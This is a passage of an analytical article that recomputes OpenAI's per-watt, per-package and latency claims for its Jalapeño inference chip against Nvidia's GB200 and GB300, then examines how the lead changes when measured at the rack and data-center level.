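# What the Jalapeño chip's gain per watt over Nvidia's GB300 means for OpenAI's computing capacity and costs

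## What OpenAI announced and the terms needed to judge it

Jalapeño is a chip that OpenAI designed for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. OpenAI and its partner Broadcom, a chipmaker, unveiled it on 24 June 2026. OpenAI (2026) then promised performance per watt "substantially better" than the state of the art but gave no figures. Those came on 25 August 2026, the day three OpenAI engineers presented the chip at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers, in a talk titled "You Can Just Build Things … Chips" (Hot Chips, 2026).

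OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) mainly claims that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt, at peak throughput, as the systems OpenAI compared it with, which use Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 accelerators. The tests covered three models whose weights anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. OpenAI also reported that the time to a complete answer was 1.7 to 3.6 times lower.

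OpenAI presented the results as evidence of a "full-stack advantage", meaning that a company that designs its models, serving software and chips together can use each to improve the others. It also said that getting more work from the same power would let it serve more demand, lower the cost of a successful result and make revenue grow faster than the cost of serving. Friar's post of the same day, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, described the chip as part of a compute strategy that runs from data centers to consumer devices. But OpenAI measured only tokens per second per watt, and working out capacity or cost from that requires further facts.

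### What kind of chip it is

OpenAI classes Jalapeño as an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), which Arm's *What Is ASIC?* defines as a circuit custom-designed for a particular task. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built GPUs to render images, but the same parallel arithmetic suits AI models, so one GPU can train a model, serve it or run unrelated workloads. An ASIC is less flexible but can perform better on its particular task, according to IBM's *What is AI hardware?*.

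*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls the chip a "generalized inference chip" because it runs models from other laboratories as well as OpenAI's own. OpenAI did not design the chip for training, for which it still depends heavily on Nvidia and others, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*.

OpenAI is also keeping the chip for itself. Its hardware chief, Richard Ho, told Axios that OpenAI needs so many that he could not imagine when it would sell any. A month later, however, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (Roach, 2026) reported that the company had not ruled out a broader rollout. Because the chip is for internal use, TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* does not count it as a direct competitor to Nvidia. The comparison matters mostly to OpenAI, which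 must choose what to put in its own data centers.

In August the chip existed only as engineering samples. OpenAI supplied all the performance numbers. Shan and colleagues checked the benchmark runs in person at OpenAI's lab but did not run the full benchmark suite. Their checks show that the chip works, but OpenAI's choice of tests is still open to question. OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start from the hiring of the team in 2024.

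OpenAI planned to begin deploying the chip by the end of 2026, with only a limited number of systems that year. In December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data center that OpenAI will lease from SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed company.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The request in OpenAI's tests had a nominal 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so by that estimate the model read about 6,000 words and wrote about 750.

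The work has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all 8,000 prompt tokens in parallel by multiplying large matrices. It uses each of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) for thousands of tokens after fetching it from memory, so arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill produces the first token of the answer and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for every token so far. With this cache, the chip doesn't have to reprocess the prompt at each later step.

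During decode, the next phase, the model generates the remaining 999 tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before. The chip must read the weights from memory again for every token, and when it handles a single request, each read serves only one token. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the arithmetic units, now limits the speed.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) quantifies this using an older Nvidia GPU, the A100, and a small model with 7 billion parameters and 14 gigabytes of weights. The GPU's memory delivers 2,039 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes about 7 milliseconds, and a single user gets at most about 145 tokens a second. Its arithmetic units can perform 312 trillion operations a second, enough for about 22,000 tokens a second at two operations per parameter. Serving one user therefore leaves more than 99 percent of the arithmetic capacity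 idle.

The general rule is the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out as

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

where P is the peak arithmetic rate, B the memory bandwidth and I the number of operations the workload performs per byte it moves. The two limits meet where I equals P divided by B. For the A100 that is about 153 operations per byte, while decode for a single user manages about one.

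OpenAI's timings suggest that decode takes far longer than prefill. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's shortest time between tokens was 1.43 milliseconds and its lowest time for a whole request was 1.65 seconds. If both figures come from the same run, decode took about 1.43 seconds and everything else, including prefill, took about 0.22 seconds. Output tokens were therefore one ninth of the total but took almost seven eighths of the time. This matters for the headline result because OpenAI's throughput figures count "mixed" tokens, input and output together, and eight of every nine are prompt tokens.

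Operators have two main ways to use the idle arithmetic capacity. One is batching, in which the chip decodes for many users at once, so reading the weights once yields a token for each user. The benefit is limited because each request has its own KV cache, and the chip must read all of them.

The other is speculative decoding. A draft model that needs little compute proposes several tokens, the large model checks them in one pass, and the system keeps those before the first one it rejects. SemiAnalysis' *Speculative decoding* explains that an exact implementation leaves the distribution of the large model's answers unchanged. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that in the version OpenAI showed at Hot Chips, seven short draft turns and one pass of the large model produce up to eight tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens would then need at least 125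 passes of the large model, or 250 if each pass produced four tokens on average. Multi-token prediction (MTP) is one form of speculative decoding. OpenAI labels its headline comparisons STP, for single-token prediction, which means they don't use speculative decoding.

### Watts, joules and the price of speed

A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. Dividing tokens per second by watts therefore cancels the seconds:

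(tokens / second) ÷ (joules / second) = tokens / joule

OpenAI's charts use tokens per second per kilowatt, which is equivalent to tokens per kilojoule. The inverse is energy per token. If a chip does 1.5 times as much work per watt, it uses 33 percent less energy per token, and at 1.9 times it uses 47 percent less.

This holds only if the watts are those the chip actually draws, but OpenAI divided by rated package power. A package is one accelerator as mounted on a board, including its compute dies and their memory. Its rating, called thermal design power (TDP), is the maximum sustained power it is designed for. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, the GB200 at 1,200 and the GB300 at 1,400. In the tests, Jalapeño's sustained draw stayed at or below 550 watts. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns that measured chip power is not interchangeable with the power an operator must provision for a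 whole facility. A package rating differs from both, and it leaves out hosts, networking and cooling.

Serving more users in one batch reduces the energy used per token but slows each user's output. The table extends the A100 example to show this, assuming for illustration that each request's KV cache takes 1 gigabyte and the accelerator draws a steady 400 watts. Each decode step then has to move 14 gigabytes of weights, regardless of the number of users, plus 1 gigabyte per user.

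| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in all | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 GB | 7.4 ms | 136 | 136 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 18 GB | 8.8 ms | 113 | 453 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 30 GB | 14.7 ms | 68 | 1,087 | 2.7 |
| 64 | 78 GB | 38.3 ms | 26 | 1,673 | 4.2 |

Going from one user to 64 multiplies the output per joule by twelve but cuts each user's speed to about a fifth. The gains also shrink as the batch grows, and the last step quadruples the batch but adds only 54 percent to the output. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found the same pattern in tests of three Qwen models, where throughput flattened and each decode step became slower as batches grew.

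Interactivity is the speed at which one user receives output, measured in tokens per second. It is the inverse of the time between tokens, so 50 tokens per second means one every 20 milliseconds. That may be fast enough for a person reading a chat, but the delays add up for a coding agent that works through dozens of steps in sequence.

The table can be plotted as a graph, with interactivity on the horizontal axis and tokens per joule on the vertical axis. The curve starts high on the left, where large batches produce slow tokens that each use little energy, and falls to the right, where the machine serves a single user. An engineer who tries many configurations will get many more points, most of them worse on both measures than some other point. Removing those leaves what SemiAnalysis calls the *Pareto frontier*, which shows the best throughput a system reaches at each level of interactivity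 and has no single point that is best for everyone.

The gap between two chips' frontiers can be much larger at some speeds than at others. Suppose a second chip has twice the memory bandwidth of the one in the table and draws the same 400 watts. At a batch of 64, it produces twice as many tokens per joule. But at 136 tokens a second per user, the first chip's fastest speed, the second can read 30 gigabytes per step and serve 16 users where the first serves one, so it produces 16 times as many tokens per joule. This is how OpenAI can report, for the same pair of chips on DeepSeek R1, a lead of 1.7 times at peak throughput and more than 100 times at the GB300's fastest speed.

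The headline range of 1.5 to 1.9 comes from the left end of the graph. It compares the systems' highest throughputs, regardless of the speed each user got, so it is most relevant to bulk work where nobody is waiting. SemiAnalysis' *Interactivity* cautions that comparing hardware at unmatched speeds can be misleading about which is better.

### What a judge of the claim has to settle

1. Do OpenAI's published figures yield 1.5 to 1.9, and which model and which Nvidia chip does each end of the range belong to?
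2. Which power should the tokens be divided by: that of the package, the rack or the whole data center?
3. Why does the chip do more per watt? If the cause is newer memory and manufacturing, Nvidia's next generation gets much of the same benefit. A better architecture would be harder to match.
4. Does a single request of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out resemble what OpenAI serves, and is Blackwell the right rival when Nvidia had begun shipping its successor, Vera Rubin, by August 2026?
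5. Is power what limits OpenAI? If chips or money run out first, more tokens per watt add little capacity.
6. How much capacity does the gain add, given how many chips arrive and when, and does OpenAI's electricity use fall or does the company simply serve more?
7. How much of the cost of inference depends on power at all, and how much on the price of the chip?

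## Recomputing the 1.5 to 1.9 ratio from OpenAI's figures

The claim that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt is based on six numbers in the appendix to OpenAI's August post. For each of the three models, the appendix gives the highest throughput of Jalapeño and of one Nvidia system, in mixed tokens per second per kilowatt of rated package power.

| Model | Nvidia chip and rating | Jalapeño | Nvidia | Ratio (calculated) |
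|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200, 1,200 W | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300, 1,400 W | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.67 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300, 1,400 W | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.53 |

The arithmetic holds, but the figures are comparable only across a row, between chips running the same model. Both makers' chips process roughly four times as many tokens on GPT-OSS as on the other models, mainly because GPT-OSS is much smaller. It has 120 billion parameters, while DeepSeek R1 has 670 billion and Kimi K2.5 has a trillion.

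OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis maintains. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes the method under the benchmark's earlier name. A client program keeps a fixed number of requests in progress and records the total throughput and the speed each user gets. It then repeats the run with different numbers of simultaneous requests and with the model split over different numbers of chips. The best results form the Pareto frontier, and the peak is the highest throughput on it. The full prompt length is 8,192 tokens and the answer length is 1,024. The client shortens each prompt at random to between 80 and 100 percent of its full length, which is presumably why OpenAI calls its workload "nominal".

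Counting prompt and answer tokens together makes the absolute numbers eight or nine times larger than counting answer tokens alone. The ratios barely change, because both systems handled the same mix of prompt and answer tokens.

### The 1.9 belongs to the older Nvidia chip

OpenAI's ratio was 1.9 against the GB200 and 1.5 to 1.7 against the GB300. OpenAI's summary doesn't separate the two, and much of the press coverage merged them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* put "up to 1.9x" in its headline next to the 1,400-watt chip, although the 1.9 came from the test against the GB200. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Says Its Jalapeno Chip Beats Nvidia GB300* gave 1.5 to 1.9 as the result "across the board". Friar cited the GPT-OSS test first in her post and referred only to "commercial systems". TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño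 chip* matched each ratio to the right model and rival, and noted that OpenAI had published no result for GPT-OSS on the GB300.

Public data suggest that OpenAI did not get its best ratio by choosing a chip that was easier to beat. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72* compares the two Nvidia chips on the same workload of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At 64 tokens per second per user, the GB300 processes 9,986 tokens per second, 11 percent more than the GB200's 8,980. But the GB300's power rating is 17 percent higher. Per watt of rated power, the GB200 processes 5 percent more tokens at that speed and 11 percent more at 141 tokens per second per user.

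If GPT-OSS followed the same pattern, a test against the GB300 would have produced a ratio of about 2, slightly above the 1.9 OpenAI published. The 1.9 may therefore reflect the choice of model more than the choice of comparison chip. This is a guess based on a different model, at speeds above the one where throughput peaks. OpenAI changed the model and the comparison chip together, so its figures can't separate the two effects. The evidence supports a ratio of 1.5 to 1.7 for the GB300 specifically.

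Several reports also got the order of the models wrong. TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* and Outlook Business' *OpenAI said its Jalapeno chip outperformed Nvidia’s GB300 in power efficiency*, which was relaying Bloomberg, said the advantage was widest on Kimi. ServeTheHome said Kimi had the largest relative gap. In the appendix, Kimi has the smallest gain per watt of the three models and doesn't lead on any other measure.

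OpenAI says the chip's advantage "widened further" on its own frontier models, and infers that the design becomes more valuable as workloads grow. It gave no figures for those models. Among the public models, only DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 were compared against the same rival chip, and every ratio OpenAI reports is lower for Kimi, the larger model. Two models with different designs are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support the one OpenAI describes.

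### Work per package

Jalapeño is rated at half the power of the GB300, so if each package did the same amount of work, Jalapeño would do twice as much per watt. The actual ratios are below 2, so a Jalapeño package must do less work than a GB300 package. Multiplying OpenAI's per-watt figures by each package's rated power shows how much less.

| Model | Jalapeño, tokens/s per package | Nvidia, tokens/s per package | Jalapeño relative to Nvidia | Jalapeño packages to match 1,000 of Nvidia's | Rated power, Jalapeño against Nvidia |
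|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (GB200) | 59,814 | 53,952 | 111% | 902 | 631 against 1,200 kW |
| DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | 13,749 | 16,493 | 83% | 1,200 | 840 against 1,400 kW |
| Kimi K2.5 (GB300) | 12,737 | 16,607 | 77% | 1,304 | 913 against 1,400 kW |

At peak throughput, a GB300 package does 20 percent more work than a Jalapeño package on DeepSeek and 30 percent more on Kimi. TechRadar put the range at 20 to 25 percent, which is too low for Kimi. Only the GB200 does less work than Jalapeño, by about a tenth. A headline that describes the 700-watt Jalapeño as "outpacing" the 1,400-watt GB300 is therefore correct about response times but not about throughput.

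Replacing 1,000 GB300s would take 1,200 to 1,300 Jalapeños, with 35 to 40 percent less rated power in total. Each Jalapeño is rated at about half the power of a GB300, but the total saving is smaller because more of them are needed for the same output. OpenAI would also have to obtain, house and connect the extra packages.

TechRadar said that measuring performance per kilowatt involved a degree of cherry-picking, since the GB300 is the more powerful chip. OpenAI argued that performance per unit of power is the more useful standard. That is a good argument for a company short of electricity. The package is also a somewhat arbitrary unit, because Jalapeño has one compute die and the GB300 has two. Both are rated at 700 watts per die, so a comparison per die would give the same 1.5 and 1.7 as the comparison per watt. The number of packages matters more to a buyer who pays by the package or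 can't get enough of them.

The per-package figures for Nvidia's GB200 can also be compared with SemiAnalysis' public measurements. On GPT-OSS, SemiAnalysis lists the GB200 at 52,037 tokens per second per chip, at 78 tokens per second per user. OpenAI's figure implies 53,952, which is within 4 percent, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have understated the GB200. The gap is larger on Kimi, where SemiAnalysis lists 9,986 tokens per second per chip at 64 tokens per second per user and OpenAI's figure implies 16,607. The two are still compatible, because SemiAnalysis' measurements extend down to 26 tokens per second per user, where throughput per chip should be higher.

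### Energy per token

Inverting OpenAI's figures gives the energy per token. For a ratio r, the saving is 1 − 1/r.

| Model | Jalapeño, millijoules per mixed token | Nvidia, millijoules per mixed token | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (GB200) | 11.7 | 22.2 | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | 50.9 | 84.9 | 40% |
| Kimi K2.5 (GB300) | 55.0 | 84.3 | 35% |

With the unrounded Kimi ratio, the smallest saving is 35 percent instead of 33, and the savings against the GB300 alone range from 35 to 40 percent.

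A whole request of 9,000 tokens on DeepSeek takes about 460 joules (0.13 watt-hours) on Jalapeño and 760 joules (0.21 watt-hours) on the GB300. These figures use rated package power, not measured consumption, and assume the batch size at which each system is most efficient.

### Latency

OpenAI's second set of ratios covers speed, measured as the lowest time for a complete request and the shortest time between tokens. Neither measure accounts for power.

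| Model | Complete request, Jalapeño against Nvidia | Ratio | Time between tokens, Jalapeño against Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (GB200) | 1.03 against 1.80 s | 1.7 | 0.69 against 1.87 ms | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | 1.65 against 5.99 s | 3.6 | 1.43 against 5.90 ms | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 (GB300) | 1.56 against 5.31 s | 3.4 | 1.44 against 5.48 ms | 3.8 |

The ratios for a complete request are lower because a shorter time between tokens speeds up only decode, and a request also includes prefill and overhead. On DeepSeek and Kimi, decode takes up most of the time on both chips, so the ratio for a complete request is close to the ratio for time between tokens.

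Suppose a GPT-OSS answer has 900 tokens and each chip's two figures come from the same run. Decode then takes 0.62 seconds on Jalapeño and 1.68 seconds on the GB200, which leaves about 0.4 seconds for everything else on Jalapeño and 0.1 on the GB200. On this small model, Jalapeño would take longer on the work outside decode, which would cancel part of its lead.

The figure of 900 tokens is an assumption, but the answers do seem to have been shorter than the nominal 1,024 tokens. Generating 1,024 tokens on the GB200 at 1.87 milliseconds each would take 1.91 seconds, longer than the 1.80 seconds OpenAI gives for the complete request. Either the answers averaged fewer than about 965 tokens, or OpenAI calculated the time per token and the total time differently, for instance using a median for one and a mean for the other.

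A latency ratio also doesn't account for how many chips worked on the request. Splitting a model over more chips lets them read its weights in parallel, which shortens the time between tokens but occupies more hardware. Shan and colleagues report that within eight days OpenAI's engineers went from splitting a large model over eight Jalapeños to splitting it over 32. If the fastest runs used 32, a single user's request occupied chips with a combined rating of 22 kilowatts. Multiplying the latency ratio by the ratio per watt would not give a valid measure of overall superiority.

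OpenAI says in its post that Jalapeño delivered "2.1 to 4.1 times higher performance" for highly interactive workloads, but the appendix doesn't show where this range comes from. The 4.1 matches the ratio for time between tokens on DeepSeek, but the lowest ratio for that measure is 2.7, and 2.1 doesn't appear anywhere in the appendix.

It may come from another test OpenAI showed at Hot Chips, in which the GB300 used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not. ServeTheHome reports a peak ratio of 1.5 and a latency ratio of 2.2 for that test. Both fall within the ranges OpenAI gave for its main comparisons, so including the test would not have changed those ranges, though it might have lowered the bottom of the interactive range. Tom's Hardware gives a range of 8.6 to 104.3 for throughput at the rival's fastest speed. The 8.6 is also missing from the appendix, which fits the same explanation,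 though OpenAI has not confirmed it.

### Where the factors of 54, 104 and 56 come from

The most dramatic numbers in the appendix compare throughput per kilowatt at the highest speed the Nvidia system can give a single user.

| Model | Speed, tokens/s per user | Jalapeño, mixed tokens/s per kW | Nvidia, mixed tokens/s per kW | Ratio | Jalapeño's fall from its own peak | Nvidia's fall from its own peak |
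|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (GB200) | 535 | 22,935 | 427 | 53.7 | 3.7-fold | 105-fold |
| DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | 169 | 12,258 | 118 | 104.3 | 1.6-fold | 100-fold |
| Kimi K2.5 (GB300) | 182 | 6,744 | 120 | 56.1 | 2.7-fold | 99-fold |

The last two columns, calculated from the appendix, explain the result. On DeepSeek, Jalapeño leads by a factor of 1.7 at peak throughput. Raising the speed to 169 tokens per second per user cuts the GB300's throughput by a factor of 100 and Jalapeño's by a factor of 1.6, which increases the lead to about 104 (1.7 × 100 ÷ 1.6). Nearly all of that ratio comes from the drop in the GB300's throughput.

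The collapse happens because the system is serving very few users at once. A request of 9,000 tokens that takes 5.99 seconds is about 1,500 mixed tokens per second. At 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, a GB300 package delivers 165 tokens per second, so each user occupies about nine packages. A Jalapeño package delivers about 8,600 tokens per second at the same speed per user, enough for nearly six users. Shan and colleagues confirm that, on GPT-OSS, the gap of more than 50-fold occurs where the GB200 handles one request at a time.

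Public measurements show that each chip's throughput falls steeply as the speed per user rises. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 FP4* gives figures for DeepSeek R1 without speculative decoding, on a lighter workload of 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. At 59 tokens per second per user, a GB300 system handles about 3,000 requests at once and each chip processes 6,821 tokens per second. At 98, the system handles about 113 requests and each chip processes 560 tokens per second. At 138, it handles only about eight requests, each chip processes 180 tokens per second, and the cost per million tokens has risen from 9 cents to $3.56. Few operators would run a GB300 this way, particularly since speculative decoding raises its throughput 21-fold at 138 tokens per second per user.

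Jalapeño's advantage is also large well below the GB300's top speed. Shan and colleagues report that on Kimi, at 100 tokens per second per user, Jalapeño has more than nine times the throughput of the next best chip. Its lead on that model thus grows from 1.5 times at peak throughput to about nine times at a speed that would suit a coding agent, and to 56 times at the end of the GB300's range. Which ratio applies to OpenAI depends on how fast it needs to serve its users. The 56 applies only to a service that requires 182 tokens per second and would otherwise run on GB300s without speculative decoding.

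### Who produced the results and who watched

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI* states that OpenAI, not an independent testing organization, produced the results. TNW, which had warned about vendor benchmarks in June, also noted that "these are still OpenAI's numbers".

This was not independent testing, although it is considerably better than a company's unsupported word. InferenceX belongs to an outside firm, whose analysts attended at OpenAI's invitation and used OpenAI's hardware. Shan and colleagues write that "we ran the benchmark with OpenAI engineers in the lab", but they later say that they only checked runs in person and did not check the full suite.

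They also checked the chip's answers, which was necessary because a chip can gain speed at the expense of accuracy by rounding its numbers more coarsely. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems, all three models scored about as well as they did on Nvidia chips, so the throughput is unlikely to have come from a badly degraded model. But GSM8K problems are short, so the check might not reveal errors that appear only with prompts of thousands of tokens.

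The Nvidia and Jalapeño figures in each ratio rest on different evidence. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI took Nvidia's figures from the InferenceX frontier as it stood in July 2026. Those results are public, and Chen and colleagues had asked Nvidia to submit configurations for the benchmark, so OpenAI could not have lowered the results by configuring Nvidia's chips badly. The Jalapeño figures rest on OpenAI's own runs and on what SemiAnalysis saw of them. For an independent test, outsiders would have to choose the settings and run the whole suite on machines they control, which is difficult because OpenAI keeps the chip to itself.

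Jalapeño's results were also still changing when OpenAI published them. Shan and colleagues saw the chip's throughput more than double at some speeds in under two weeks as OpenAI improved the software. Nvidia's software improves too, and InferenceX exists largely because benchmark results go out of date quickly. The ratios compare an early Jalapeño in August 2026 with the best public Blackwell results from July.

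## Choosing between chip, rack and data-center power

OpenAI divided tokens by the rated power of the chip package. But the power a utility supplies to a site also runs host processors, network switches, pumps and fans. An analyst can divide the same tokens by any of four power figures, and Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 depends heavily on which one they choose.

| Denominator | What it covers | Question it answers | Jalapeño, per package | GB300, per package |
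|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated package power | The most that one accelerator and its memory may draw for long periods | How much work does the chip do within its design limit? | 0.70 kW | 1.40 kW |
| Measured chip power | What the chip drew during a test | How much electricity did the chip use? | 0.55 kW or less | Not in OpenAI's results |
| Rack power | Accelerators, host processors, switches and losses inside the rack | How much work does a complete machine do? | 1.26 to 1.41 kW (calculated) | 1.83 to 1.94 kW (calculated) |
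| All-in utility power | The rack plus its share of cooling and power distribution | How much work can a site of a given size do? | 1.38 to 1.55 kW (estimated) | 2.12 kW |

Power per package roughly doubles for Jalapeño from the first row to the last but rises by only half for the GB300, so most of Jalapeño's lead disappears at peak throughput.

### Rated and measured chip power

OpenAI used ratings to compare the systems consistently. Ratings are public and don't change with the workload, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Manufacturers also have some choice in setting them. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, has ratings from 900 to 1,150 watts per compute die, according to Shan and colleagues. Lowering the rating raises throughput per rated watt if throughput falls by a smaller percentage than the rating.

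In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño drew a sustained 550 watts or less, at most 79 percent of its 700-watt rating. Dividing by 550 watts instead of 700 would raise its performance per watt by 27 percent. If the GB300's figure stayed at 1,400 watts, Jalapeño's lead would grow from 1.67 to 2.12 times on DeepSeek R1 and from 1.53 to 1.95 times on Kimi K2.5. OpenAI did not make this comparison, and it would be unfair because it uses measured power for Jalapeño but rated power for the GB300.

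The GB300 probably ran below its rating too. Chen and colleagues explain that when memory bandwidth limits decode, a system should never reach its TDP. The comparison depends on how far below its rating each chip ran, so the table keeps Jalapeño at 550 watts and calculates the ratio for several possible GB300 power draws.

| Assumed GB300 draw | Share of its rating | Lead on DeepSeek R1 | Lead on Kimi K2.5 |
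|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 W | 100% | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| 1,200 W | 86% | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| 1,100 W | 79% | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 W | 71% | 1.52 | 1.39 |
| 900 W | 64% | 1.36 | 1.25 |

If the GB300 drew 1,100 watts, it would be using the same share of its rated power as Jalapeño, and the published ratios would hold. If it drew less, OpenAI's use of rated power overstates Jalapeño's advantage. Since 550 watts is an upper limit, Jalapeño may have drawn less at peak throughput, which would raise every ratio in the table.

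Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding-agent sessions on systems including Nvidia's GB300 and counts how many agents each system can serve at once. Artificial Analysis then divides that number by the measured power of the GPU and its memory. The article doesn't give the wattage, but dividing Artificial Analysis' per-accelerator results by its per-megawatt results would give the power per GPU. The workload is very different from the one in OpenAI's test, with prompts that average about 27,000 tokens and can exceed 100,000.

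TechInsights' *NVIDIA HGX B300 Benchmarking for AI Infrastructure* is a closer match. It covers a server with eight B300 chips, which are from the same Blackwell Ultra generation as the GB300. TechInsights ran DeepSeek R1 on the server with an unofficial version of InferenceX and measured power at the wall socket, but published the results only in its full report. InferenceX can report a chip's average power as a share of its TDP, although SemiAnalysis withholds measured energy when the sensor data are unreliable. A fair comparison by measured power would need such a reading for the GB300 at peak throughput.

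### What the racks draw

A Jalapeño system takes up two racks. Shan and colleagues describe an accelerator rack with 16 trays of eight chips each, 128 in all, and eight trays of network switches. Six of the switch trays connect the 128 chips to one another, and the other two connect the rack to up to 15 others. A second rack holds 16 host computers, one for each tray of chips. Each host has two AMD processors and connects to its tray with eight cables.

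The accelerator rack draws 130 kilowatts. The host rack draws 31 kilowatts in production, but the operator sets aside about 50 for it. The two racks together therefore need 161 kilowatts (1.26 per chip) based on the host rack's production draw, or about 180 kilowatts (1.41 per chip) based on the capacity set aside.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 fits 72 GPUs and 36 host processors into one rack. Its makers and suppliers give similar power figures:

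- Lenovo lists 118 kilowatts of liquid-cooled and 18 kilowatts of air-cooled equipment, for a total of 136.
- GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives a maximum of 140 kilowatts per rack.
- ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72* cites a brochure from the manufacturer Supermicro for a typical operating power of 132 to 140 kilowatts.
- Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, designed its supporting infrastructure for up to 142 kilowatts per rack, as reported in ITWeb's *Vertiv develops energy-efficient cooling, power reference architecture for NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 platform* (2025).

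Dividing the rack's 132 to 140 kilowatts by its 72 GPUs gives 1.83 to 1.94 kilowatts per GPU. Together with the peak throughput per package from OpenAI's appendix, these figures give a rough estimate of throughput per kilowatt of rack power. The estimate assumes that every package in a full rack performs equally well.

| Step (calculated) | Jalapeño | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 128 | 72 |
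| Power, including hosts | 161 to 180 kW | 132 to 140 kW |
| DeepSeek R1, tokens/s per package | 13,749 | 16,493 |
| DeepSeek R1, tokens/s for the whole system | 1.76 million | 1.19 million |
| DeepSeek R1, tokens/s per kW | 9,777 to 10,931 | 8,482 to 8,996 |
| Kimi K2.5, tokens/s per package | 12,737 | 16,607 |
| Kimi K2.5, tokens/s for the whole system | 1.63 million | 1.20 million |
| Kimi K2.5, tokens/s per kW | 9,057 to 10,126 | 8,541 to 9,058 |

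Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek falls from 1.67 to between 1.09 and 1.29, and its lead on Kimi from 1.53 to between 1.00 and 1.19. The ends of these ranges are the least likely because they pair a high figure for one system with a low one for the other. Using the host rack's production draw and Lenovo's 136 kilowatts gives leads of 1.25 on DeepSeek and 1.15 on Kimi. Using the larger host allowance and GIGABYTE's maximum gives 1.15 on DeepSeek and 1.06 on Kimi.

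Jalapeño's lead shrinks at the rack level because a low-power chip still needs other equipment around it. Subtracting the packages' rated power from the rack totals leaves 0.56 to 0.71 kilowatts of other power per Jalapeño and 0.43 to 0.54 per GB300. These amounts are similar, but the Jalapeño package has half the GB300's power rating and a lower peak throughput on these models.

The hosts account for most of the drop. Without them, the DeepSeek lead would be 1.5 to 1.6. But leaving them out would create another unfair comparison, since the GB300 figure includes its host processors. OpenAI could regain much of the lost lead by running the chips with fewer hosts or with hosts that use less power.

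Several things could move the estimate:

- Shan and colleagues don't specify whether the 130 kilowatts is a typical draw or a provisioned maximum. The chips' ratings add up to only 90 kilowatts, which leaves 40 for switches, losses and anything else in a rack that contains no hosts. If part of that is headroom, Jalapeño's lead in actual use is larger. To keep the full 1.67 against a 136-kilowatt GB300 rack, the two Jalapeño racks together would have to draw no more than about 121 kilowatts.
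- Jalapeño's total includes the switches that link up to 16 racks. The GB300 rack figure may leave out the equivalent equipment, since GIGABYTE reserves separate space for the InfiniBand or Ethernet switches that connect its racks. Adding those would help Jalapeño.
- A full rack may process fewer tokens per chip than the benchmark runs did, on either side.
- OpenAI tested the first version of the silicon, called A0. Shan and colleagues report that a revised version, B0, was already in production at the factory and would do roughly 25 percent more work per watt. If all of that comes as higher throughput at the same power, the rack-level leads rise by 25 percent too. If it comes as lower chip power at the same throughput, they rise by only 11 to 13 percent, because the hosts and switches would use as much as before.

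The estimate doesn't cover GPT-OSS, for which OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the GB200, a different Nvidia rack.

### From the rack to the utility connection

A data center also needs power for cooling and loses some in transformers and wiring. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. SemiAnalysis' *Power usage effectiveness* puts modern AI facilities with liquid cooling near 1.1 or below. At a PUE of 1.1, a 136-kilowatt rack needs about 150 kilowatts from the utility, compared with 204 at a PUE of 1.5.

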